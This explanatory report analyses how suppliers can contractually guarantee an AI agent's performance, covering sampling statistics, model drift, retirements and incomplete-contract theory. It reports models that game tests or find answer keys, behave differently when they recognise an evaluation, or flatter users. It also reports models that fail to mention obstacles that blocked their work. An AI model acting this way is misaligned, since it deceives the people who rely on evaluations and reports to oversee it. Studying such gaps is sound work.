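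Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. In terms of errors, it is:

true error rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the corrected result is (2.78% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 2%. The retailer must estimate the grader's two rates by having people review some of the same decisions, and any mistake in those estimates carries over into the result. If people have checked 1,000 correct decisions and 100 wrong ones, the corrected result has a margin of about 0.8 percentage points either way, even though the grader has graded every decision. Having people review 1,100 random decisions would give almost the same margin without a grader.

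The correction can also mislead when the retailer reuses it for a different agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) scores a grader by adding the share of right answers it identifies correctly to the share of wrong answers it identifies correctly, then subtracting 1. A perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Using the same correction for two models can make the worse one look better, with a narrow margin of error around that wrong result.

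The retailer can prove a breach of the 2% limit more simply by having people check only the decisions that the grader flags as suspicious. If the agent made 300 wrong decisions, the grader would flag about 270 of them along with 97 correct ones, and staff could sort them in about twelve hours. Confirming 270 errors would prove that the month's total exceeded 200, however many the grader missed. UK AISI similarly reports the cases of cheating that its automated monitor detects as a lower bound.

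### When the sample misleads

All these calculations depend on the reviewed cases resembling the ones the promise covers. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Suppose the agent gets 1% of simple refunds wrong and 6% of disputed ones. If disputes make up 10% of cases during the pilot, its error rate is 1.5%. If they rise to 30% after Christmas, the rate becomes 2.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

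The ways people use AI have changed, so recent messages make better test material than old ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model answer them before release. In related work, OpenAI had five models answer roughly 100,000 older public conversations and compared their failures with those seen in current use.

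Testing a system on ordinary messages doesn't measure how often it fails under attack. A phrase that tricks the system into issuing undeserved refunds may never come up in a pilot, and once customers share it, the error rate depends on how many of them want refunds they aren't owed.

Repeated runs can make a test look larger than it is. If a tester writes 50 refund cases and runs each ten times, the 500 results are not independent, because an agent that fails a case once will often fail it again. The usual adjustment divides the number of results by the factor in the insurer's formula, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is now the number of runs per case. If the correlation *ρ* between runs is 0.5, the 500 results give about as much information as 91 independent ones.

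A model may also have seen the test questions in training, or it may find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, worked out which test it was probably taking, found the answer key and used it.

### Models that recognise a test

The Opus 4.6 case is extreme, but many current models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. *Like US models, Chinese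 AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report published with the model) reports that the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Anthropic also examined models' internal activity and found signs that the models thought they were being tested in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

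A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a guarantee only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The clearest case is in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

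*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that a model's misaligned behaviour rose moderately when researchers suppressed one internal signal associated with being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the episodes that prompted it may have differed in other ways.

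In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misidentifies the purpose of a test may fail it even if it would handle the same situation well in real work.

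A supplier therefore can't simply add a safety margin to its test results, because it may not know which way they are biased. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of tests, under a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real use. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

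The retailer can avoid most of this problem by checking the 2% limit against refund decisions the agent has already made for real customers, because there is then no test for the agent to recognise or answer key to leak. Whether the agent can recognise a test matters more in the pilot before signing, and for promises about behaviour so rare or harmful that testers have to stage it.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

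Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a record of past cases into a guaranteed error rate for the next one. It works with any model, because it doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answers. The retailer could use it to decide which refund cases the agent may settle alone:

1. Collect 999 past cases with known correct decisions that played no part in training the agent.
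2. Give each case a score for how badly the agent's output fits the correct decision, such as 1 minus the probability the agent assigned to it.
3. Sort the scores and take the 980th smallest as the cut-off.
4. In each new case, keep every possible decision (approve, refuse or refund in part) whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The decisions kept will include the correct one at least 98% of the time. This is because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 98% chance of being among the 980 smallest.

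If only one decision remains, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, an employee decides. The agent's mistakes then amount to at most 2% of all cases. They can be a larger share of the cases it settles alone. If it settles half, up to 4% of those may be wrong. The 98% is also an average over possible sets of past cases. With 999 past cases, the actual error rate would typically be within about half a percentage point of 2%.

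The method needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A rush of disputes after Christmas violates it, and so do customers sharing a phrase that gets refunds. A useful guarantee of one error in a million would also require about a million past cases with known answers, because with fewer the method cannot rule out any possible decision.

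### Writing a clause that someone can test

A bare promise of "at most 2% errors" leaves the parties to argue about the measurement after the results are in. The retailer's contract could settle it in advance:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Population | All refund decisions the agent made for real customers in the calendar month |
| Sample | 1,400 decisions, which an outside auditor draws at random after the month ends |
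| Grader | Two trained reviewers who apply the written refund policy separately; a named third person settles disagreements |
| Error margin | The supplier is in breach if the reviewers find 38 or more errors |
| Doubt | With 37 errors or fewer, the supplier has kept its promise |

An agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make 38 or more errors no more than about 4% of the time. The retailer should not let the supplier choose the sample. The supplier should insist on the written policy, because without it a strict reviewer could find the supplier in breach.

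Who has the burden of proof can matter as much as the 2% itself. In a sample of 500, a retailer that has to prove a breach with 95% confidence needs to find at least 16 errors. If the supplier instead has to prove with the same confidence that it kept the promise, the sample can contain no more than 4. From 5 to 15 errors, neither side can prove its case, and whoever has the burden of proof loses. Butler and Finelli use the standard terms "producer's risk" for the chance of rejecting a good system and "consumer's risk" for the chance of accepting a bad one. With the burden on the supplier, even an agent with a true error rate of 1.5% would pass only about one month in eight.

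The parties could also adjust the price according to the number of errors found in the sample. Each error in a sample of 500 represents about 20 in the whole month, which cost the retailer $1,000 at $50 each. The supplier could pay the retailer $1,000 for every sampled error above 10 and receive $1,000 for every one below 10. The supplier would then pay $5,000 for the month with 15 errors. Because payments go both ways, good and bad luck in the sampling would tend to cancel out over the year.

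## Systems that change while the contract runs

The sceptic's fourth premise, that AI systems change after signing, is true. But a monthly limit of 2% covers whatever version is running, so if the retailer's agent gets 2% of refund decisions wrong in January and 4% in June, the retailer can prove a breach in June without knowing what changed. The cause still affects the guarantee's price, because a supplier will charge more to cover changes it doesn't control.

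An agent's results can change for four reasons:

- The developer releases a new version of the underlying model.
- The developer changes how it serves the same model, meaning the hardware and software that run it.
- The developer or supplier edits the agent's standing instructions, settings or safety filters.
- The retailer changes what goes in, by rewriting its refund policy or sending the agent a different mix of cases.

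### How models have changed in use

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. It also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it got better at questions that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying primes and worse at combining facts.

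The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. An early draft of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to have lost a skill it may never have had. Some of the June code failed only because the model had put formatting marks around it.

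The objection matters for a promise about what a model can do, but much less for a promise of minimum performance. If the retailer's software expects a one-word decision and the agent starts adding a friendly introduction, refunds stop, even if a better prompt would fix the problem.

A model's name can refer to different versions over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

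In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance.

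Three infrastructure faults degraded Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 while the model version stayed the same, so a contract specifying an exact version would not have protected a retailer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and the faults produced different symptoms on each, which made the reports hard to interpret. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August and was repaired on 4 September, and detailed reports from users helped isolate the problems.

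Changed settings and instructions caused another decline in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made three changes to its coding agent and related products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users complained.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, which made the agent forgetful. The fix came on 10 April.
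- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set then revealed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, while those who used the finished products got worse results. Fortune (2026) reported that paying users of the desktop application could not undo the first change by raising the default themselves.

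### When the retailer's own cases change

A supplier can fairly object to paying for a decline that the retailer caused. A rush of disputed refunds after Christmas, for instance, can raise the agent's error rate from 1.5% to 2.5% without any change in the agent. The contract can remove this effect by fixing disputes at 10% of cases, their share during the pilot:

adjusted error rate = 0.9 × (error rate on simple refunds) + 0.1 × (error rate on disputed refunds)

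The adjusted rate stays at 1.5%, so the supplier has kept its promise and the retailer bears the cost of the extra disputes. A retailer that wants the supplier to bear this cost can apply the 2% limit to the actual mix, but the supplier will probably charge more.

To find out what changed, the retailer can store a set of past cases with known correct decisions and run it through the agent every month. If the live error rate rises while the score on the stored cases holds steady, the incoming cases have probably changed. If both get worse, the agent has probably changed. The retailer must update the correct decisions whenever it rewrites its refund policy, or the test will count decisions that follow the new rules as errors. It should also expect some variation in the results even when the agent hasn't changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave different answers to repeated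 questions at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

### Why "no worse than before" needs a list

Buyers' lawyers often ask for a promise that updates will not make a product materially worse. OpenAI's November 2026 models illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

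Whether such an update is an improvement depends on the customer. A company that gives an agent wide access to its systems may care most about preventing improper actions. The retailer might prefer the older model, because an agent that can't open an order record and doesn't say so may decide on a refund without the facts.

If the supplier promises only that the agent will be no worse overall, it can offset a serious decline in one area with gains elsewhere. A promise that nothing at all will get worse is too strict, because on a long list of measures at least one will probably show a decline by chance. A workable promise lists the measures and how far each may move:

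| Measure | Result in January | Limit after any update |
|---|---|---|
| Refund decisions that are wrong | 1.5% | At most 2% |
| Messages resolved | 64% | At least 60% |
| Blocked tasks in which the agent reports the obstacle | 97% | At least 95% |
| Decisions in a format the retailer's software can read | 99.9% | At least 99.8% |

The list protects the retailer only against declines that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, and a customer drafting a list that month would probably have left it out too. So the retailer also needs a way to add measures during the contract, and a way to return to the old version while the parties argue about a new problem.

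### Fixed versions and retirement dates

The simplest protection against a new model is to keep using the old one. Developers often sell dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, for this purpose, but eventually retire them. The dates below come from OpenAI's retirement list and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Date in the model's name | Retirement | Notice | Time from named date to retirement |
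|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Almost 15 months |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, so a supplier could reasonably base a one-year contract on that model. A three-year contract would probably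 require switching models at least twice.

These lifetimes are a particular problem for promises about rare failures. The retailer needs about two and a half years of messages without a disclosure to rule out a rate of one in a million, and none of the models in the table lasts that long. After each switch, the old record is only indirect evidence about the new model.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that developers retire models because keeping them available is expensive and complicated. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep a model after its shutdown date. A supplier that promises the retailer a fixed version past the shutdown date would have to buy such capacity, if it can.

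Keeping an old version has other drawbacks. If customers discover a phrase that gets every refund approved, the supplier can't train the fault out of the model without creating a new version. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries if it fails to supply a safety update. A promise never to change the agent would therefore be unwise. A better contract allows urgent safety fixes and requires the supplier to test them promptly afterwards.

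The way customers use a model can also change while the model itself stays the same. In October 2026 Anthropic removed a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the newest version of its programming interface. Requests that include the setting now return an error in that version. A supplier that had lowered the temperature to get more consistent refund decisions would have to use instructions instead and test the result.

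### Testing before the switch

Notice is useful mainly because it lets the supplier compare the old and new versions while both are available. Software engineers call this a regression test. Suppose the supplier runs both versions on the same 1,000 past refund cases and gets these results:

- Both versions get 12 cases wrong.
- Only the old version gets another 8 wrong.
- Only the new version gets another 20 wrong.

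The error rate has risen from 2% to 3.2%. Only the 28 cases where one version failed and the other succeeded are evidence of which is better. If the two were equally good, the new version would have about a 2% chance of failing on 20 or more of those cases. Two separate samples of 1,000 cases, with 20 errors in one and 32 in the other, would be weaker evidence, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

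Developers expect customers to do this testing. OpenAI recommends running representative requests through both models and comparing the results, and Anthropic advises thorough tests well before the retirement date. The retailer should keep its own copy of the test cases, because developers can also retire their testing tools. OpenAI gave users of its Evals tool about six months to move before the shutdown date of 30 November 2026.

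A regression test on stored cases can't replace the monthly check of live decisions. The test works for refunds because the correct decision is known, but it can't measure whether a customer would have been satisfied with a new answer. It also wouldn't have caught Anthropic's serving faults, which began without a planned switch.

### The right to leave

Clause 2.3 of the May 2025 OpenAI agreement lets OpenAI update its services. If an update materially reduces their functionality, OpenAI must notify the customer by email. The customer then has five business days to choose to terminate, with thirty days' written notice. This right to terminate does not apply to beta or evaluation features. ConductAtlas found the same right in the version dated 1 January 2026, which it last captured on 21 October.

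This protects the retailer less than it appears to. The five days start when the customer receives OpenAI's notice, and OpenAI may not realise that an update has made the service worse. It had expected the flattering GPT-4o update to be barely noticeable. The word "functionality" is also a problem, because an agent whose error rate on refunds rises from 2% to 4% can still do everything it did before, only less well.

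Five business days is also a short time to gather evidence, since one reviewer needs about 47 hours to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%.

Leaving may be expensive as well. Under clause 11.3 of the May 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminates for cause. If the retailer has committed to $480,000 for the year and leaves after paying for six months, OpenAI could demand the other $240,000. The retailer could argue that a harmful update is cause for termination, but clause 2.3 permits such updates, so they are not obviously a breach. OpenAI's edition for US government buyers has the same five-day window, but it omits the sentence about unpaid commitments and adds a proportional refund if OpenAI discontinues a service.

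OpenAI's service terms allow it to remove custom versions of ChatGPT, and the agents that businesses set up inside ChatGPT, at any time without notice. These terms override the main agreement where the two conflict.

National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends negotiating a right to terminate if the model drifts, along with "model rollback" (returning to an earlier version). Rollback is often the better remedy for the retailer, since finding and connecting another agent could take months. It only works while the earlier version still exists, so the contract should require the supplier to keep that version ready for, say, 60 days after each switch.

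### Two legal models for permitted change

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) has rules for digital services that change during a contract. It covers consumers who pay money or, in most cases, provide personal data instead. A service must match the contract and have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect of that type of service, given the seller's public statements. The seller must supply the updates needed to keep it that way throughout the contract.

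Article 19 deals with changes that go beyond those updates. The seller may make one only if:

- the contract allows it and gives a valid reason;
- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the seller informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the seller must explain it reasonably in advance, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the seller lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

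The consumer gets more time than under clause 2.3 and can judge the change after trying it. The right also depends on harm to the consumer's use, which covers a drop in quality more naturally than "functionality" does. The unannounced GPT-4o update would be hard to reconcile with the duty to inform, as would the terms of the six consumer chatbots, which all reserved a right to change without notice. The directive does not protect the retailer, which is a business, but the retailer could write the same protections into its contract.

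The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some changes to medical devices based on tests agreed in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. For devices that use AI, the FDA expects the plan to include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

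An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, before the law existed. The software tells medical staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of a patient's heart. The application from its maker, Caption Health, included a plan for future modifications.

The retailer and its supplier could attach a similar plan to their contract. The supplier might be free to adopt a newer model if, when tested on 1,000 stored cases, it stays within every limit in the list of measures. Connecting the agent to another database would still require the retailer's consent. The parties would not have to renegotiate each update, but improvements that nobody had anticipated would be delayed.

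The comparison with medical devices is limited because Caption Guidance has one narrow purpose, while a new general-purpose model may have abilities that the plan doesn't mention. The model's developer is also not a party to the retailer's contract and can retire the old version even if every replacement fails the tests. The plan should let the retailer end the contract in that case without paying the rest of its minimum commitment.

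### Promises about future updates

Suppliers also sell abilities that a later update is supposed to bring, as Tesla did with its "Full Self-Driving" package. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all the cars it was making had the hardware needed for full self-driving. It charged thousands of dollars for the package while the software was unfinished. Tesla warned on its order page that the features then available required a driver's supervision, and that further ones depended on development and regulators' approval.

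Buyers sued Tesla in a federal court in California, arguing that it had misled them about the hardware and about how soon the cars would drive themselves. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed California buyers who were not bound to arbitrate to sue as a class, but she did not decide whether Tesla had misled them.

In a separate case, California's motor vehicle regulator adopted a judge's finding in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed its driver assistance deceptively. In February 2026, after Tesla changed its marketing, the regulator dropped its threat to suspend the company's sales licence.

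The buyers' two complaints raise different problems of proof. A car either had adequate hardware on the day of sale or it didn't, even if nobody could yet check. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, helped the buyers on this point in January 2025 by acknowledging that the company would have to replace the computers in some older cars whose owners had bought the package. The claim about software was a prediction, and it is hard to say when a prediction has failed if it had no deadline.

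The retailer would face the same difficulty if its supplier promised that the agent would "soon" handle telephone calls. The retailer could instead hold back $60,000 of the annual fee until the agent resolves half the calls in an agreed sample. If the agent didn't do so by a set date, the retailer would no longer owe the money.

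## Promises about events that nobody can describe in advance

The sceptic's first premise is that a guarantee must specify behaviour in advance, in terms that an outsider can check. The retailer's 2% limit partly avoids this requirement because it specifies a result and covers wrong refunds from any cause. But a new behaviour may cause harm that none of the agreed measures would detect. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how much the parties lose by signing an incomplete contract, one that does not specify what should happen in every relevant circumstance.

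### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that needs pure coal and locates next to a mine. The two companies sign a long-term contract, but coal has so many possible impurities that they can't specify what "pure" means. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract allows high-ash coal, which is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for low-ash coal, because the plant has no good alternative.

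Economists call it the hold-up problem when one company comes to depend on another, which then uses a gap in their contract to demand better terms. A company that expects this may build its plant somewhere less convenient to avoid depending on one supplier, so the gap does damage before anyone exploits it. A retailer that has connected an AI agent to all its systems is in a similar position if the supplier wants more money to correct a behaviour that the contract doesn't mention.

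Contracts have gaps for several reasons. The first three below are from *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002). The other two are from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares contracts with the objectives that designers give AI systems.

- Nobody foresaw the event, or nobody could describe it.
- Writing down every case would cost too much.
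- A court could not check the facts.
- The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more, or to let a judge with better information fill the gap.
- One side keeps quiet. A supplier that knows its agent struggles with disputed refunds may not suggest a clause about them, because the suggestion would reveal the weakness.

Only the gaps left by unforeseen events directly support the sceptic's premise. The parties can often close the others by paying for more drafting, keeping better logs or asking more questions.

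### Describing payoffs instead of events

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that even unforeseen events need not matter. The parties care about how much they gain or lose, so they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details later.

In their simplest example, the retailer knows that next year it will want one new function from its agent, worth $50,000 to it, but neither side can say what the function will be. The contract lets the supplier propose a function when the time comes. The retailer pays $50,000 if it accepts and nothing if it refuses. The supplier will propose the useful function, because the retailer would refuse any other. The two can share the gain through a payment at signing.

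The general version works like this:

1. At signing, the parties list the gains and losses that each might face, with their probabilities. For each case they agree how much each side should end up with.
2. After the event, both sides see what has happened. One of them reports which actions are now possible and what each action is worth to each side.
3. The other side accepts the report or challenges it.
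4. If nobody challenges the report, the parties carry out the action that gives each side what they agreed at signing.

The difficulty is getting honest reports. Hart gives a simplified version of the challenge, which the retailer could use for repair costs. Suppose an unforeseen fault appears and the contract makes the retailer pay whatever the repair costs. Both sides know that it costs $20,000, but neither could prove this in court. The supplier reports $30,000, and the retailer challenges the report:

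- The supplier pays a fine of $100,000 to a third party.
- The supplier must then choose whether to do the repair for $25,000, halfway between the two figures.
- If it agrees, it has shown that its report was false, because it would lose money at that price if the repair really cost $30,000. The retailer receives the $100,000.
- If it refuses, the challenge has failed, and the retailer pays $100,000 to the third party.

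A supplier whose true cost is $20,000 would make $5,000 by agreeing, so the retailer can challenge safely. The supplier expects this, so it reports $20,000. If the true cost were $30,000, the supplier would refuse, so the retailer would not challenge. In both cases the supplier reports its true cost and nobody pays a fine.

Maskin and Tirole proved that, under certain assumptions, such procedures give the parties the same payoffs as a contract that described every event. The parties wouldn't normally have to list every possible action either. One side could propose a single action, and the other would accept it or pay a small fee to start the full procedure.

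### The assumptions and the replies

The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- The parties can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses.
- After the event, both sides know what happened and what it is worth to each of them, and a court can check whether a proposed action is possible.
- The contract does not have to distinguish between events that leave the parties with the same gains and losses to choose among.
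- The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate.

Maskin and Tirole illustrate the third assumption with a worker who makes a widget that comes out blue if the worker tries hard and red otherwise. The colour doesn't affect the widget's value, but it would be perfect evidence of effort. If nobody foresaw the colours, the contract can't reward blue, so it must reward quality, which depends partly on luck. Similarly, an unusual pattern in an AI supplier's test logs might prove carelessness, but the parties can't tie a payment to a pattern they haven't thought of.

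The main dispute has been about renegotiation. Suppose the retailer has rightly challenged the $30,000 report. The supplier could make $5,000 by doing the repair for $25,000. But if it refuses, the retailer owes a third party $100,000, and both companies would rather cancel the fine and split the money. The supplier's half would be $50,000, so it refuses and the valid challenge fails. A retailer that expects this won't challenge, and the supplier can overstate its costs.

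*Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal 1999) studies a buyer and a seller who cannot prevent renegotiation and know that only one of many possible trades will turn out to be efficient. As the number of possible trades grows, the advantage of any long-term contract over negotiating later approaches zero. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore 1999) develops another model in response to Maskin and Tirole. These results look relevant to AI agents, which have a vast number of possible uses.

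Maskin answered that the replies assume the parties don't mind risk. If they do, the contract can replace the fine for a failed challenge with a coin toss, in which the challenger either pays the other side a huge sum or receives one. The other side gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a valid challenge fail, but the toss still deters a cautious company from making false challenges. Evans (2008) proposed a simpler contract in *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments*. One side sets the terms of trade, and the other has a permanent option to trade on those terms. Evans showed that this can produce an efficient result despite renegotiation, though the bargaining can also end in other ways.

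Hart is also uncomfortable with the assumptions behind the 1999 replies. But eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart knew of no real contract that used their procedures, and concluded that people are not as rational as the theory supposes. For a retailer choosing its clauses, the lack of real examples is a stronger objection than the dispute over renegotiation, because a procedure with $100,000 fines and coin tosses would be hard to explain to a board of directors, let alone a judge.

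### What fails when the harms are unknown

The theorem applies poorly to an AI agent with unknown abilities, even if the parties are rational and never renegotiate. The supplier has no records for estimating the losses an undiscovered ability could cause. Maskin conceded that even in ordinary trade, it may be too much to expect people to foresee their payoffs.

The retailer and the supplier may not both know what happened. The retailer sees its customers' complaints and the supplier sees the model's logs, so someone may need both to notice a harmful pattern. A court may be unable to check whether a proposed repair is possible, since removing an ability without damaging the rest of the model can be an unsolved research problem.

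The theorem also leaves out anyone who doesn't sign the contract, such as the retailer's customers. A behaviour that harms them might even be profitable for the retailer.

The parties can still use a cruder version of the idea. An indemnity already describes a payoff rather than an event, because the supplier covers a kind of loss whatever the agent did to cause it. If the supplier caps its cover for unlisted behaviour at $1 million, it still doesn't know how likely it is to have to pay, but it knows the most it could owe and can decide whether it could survive that loss.

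### Precise rules and open standards

A precise rule states in advance what someone must or must not do. An open standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves a judge or arbitrator to decide afterwards what the circumstances required. Rules and standards work very differently when an AI system shows a new behaviour.

Suppose the contract forbids the agent to disclose a customer's address. A stranger gets the agent to reveal which shop a customer collects parcels from, and at what time. The agent has not disclosed an address, so the supplier has not broken the rule, although the customer may be in more danger. A duty to take reasonable care of customers' privacy could cover this case. Rules can also forbid too much. Read literally, this one would stop the agent from giving the address to the courier.

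The disadvantage of a standard is that neither side knows exactly what it requires until someone rules on it. Scott points out in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. AI makes that assessment harder, because a judge has little settled practice to compare the supplier's testing with. Hindsight can also distort the ruling, because the test that would have revealed a behaviour looks obvious once somebody has found it.

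A contract can require reasonable care and also list steps that this care always includes, such as testing the agent every quarter with the retailer's tools connected. Anyone can check whether the supplier took the listed steps. The general duty of care covers dangers that the list leaves out.

### Clauses that do not name the behaviour

The parties can also agree how they will respond to a discovery, whatever it turns out to be. In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade group, published a model agreement that offers a useful comparison, in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*. Bridge, Costales and colleagues wrote it from the customer's side and added fallback wording for suppliers that resist.

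| Duty or right | Possible clause for the retailer | Nearest terms in the model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The supplier spends 160 hours each quarter looking for unlisted abilities | Periodic assessments of security risks |
| Disclose known faults | At signing, the supplier lists every serious fault that it has reproduced or that two customers have reported | A definition of documentation that mentions known risks |
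| Report new abilities | The supplier reports them within five business days of confirming them | Prompt notice of material changes to the model; notice of security incidents within 24 hours |
| Repair | The supplier prevents the behaviour within 30 days, as shown by an agreed test | Repair or replacement after intellectual property claims |
| Suspend | The retailer may switch off any function or data connection at once | The customer may withhold its data at any time |
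| Refund | The fee falls in proportion to the work the agent can no longer do | Refund of fees if a supplier can't resolve an intellectual property claim |
| Renegotiate | A measured event starts 30 days of talks, after which the retailer may leave | The customer may reject a change that would materially degrade the service, or end the affected part of the contract |
| Bear the loss | The supplier pays for faults that it was better placed to discover | The customer bears the consequences of using outputs unless the supplier broke the contract |

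The model agreement is much stronger than the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS. The supplier warrants that outputs will be materially accurate, accepts limits on invented answers and keeps a chosen model version available for at least 12 months. But these terms are opening positions, and Bridge and colleagues expect suppliers to resist many of them.

It requires notice when the model changes or a security incident occurs, but not when someone discovers an ability in an unchanged model. Yet much of what users have found in released models was there from the start.

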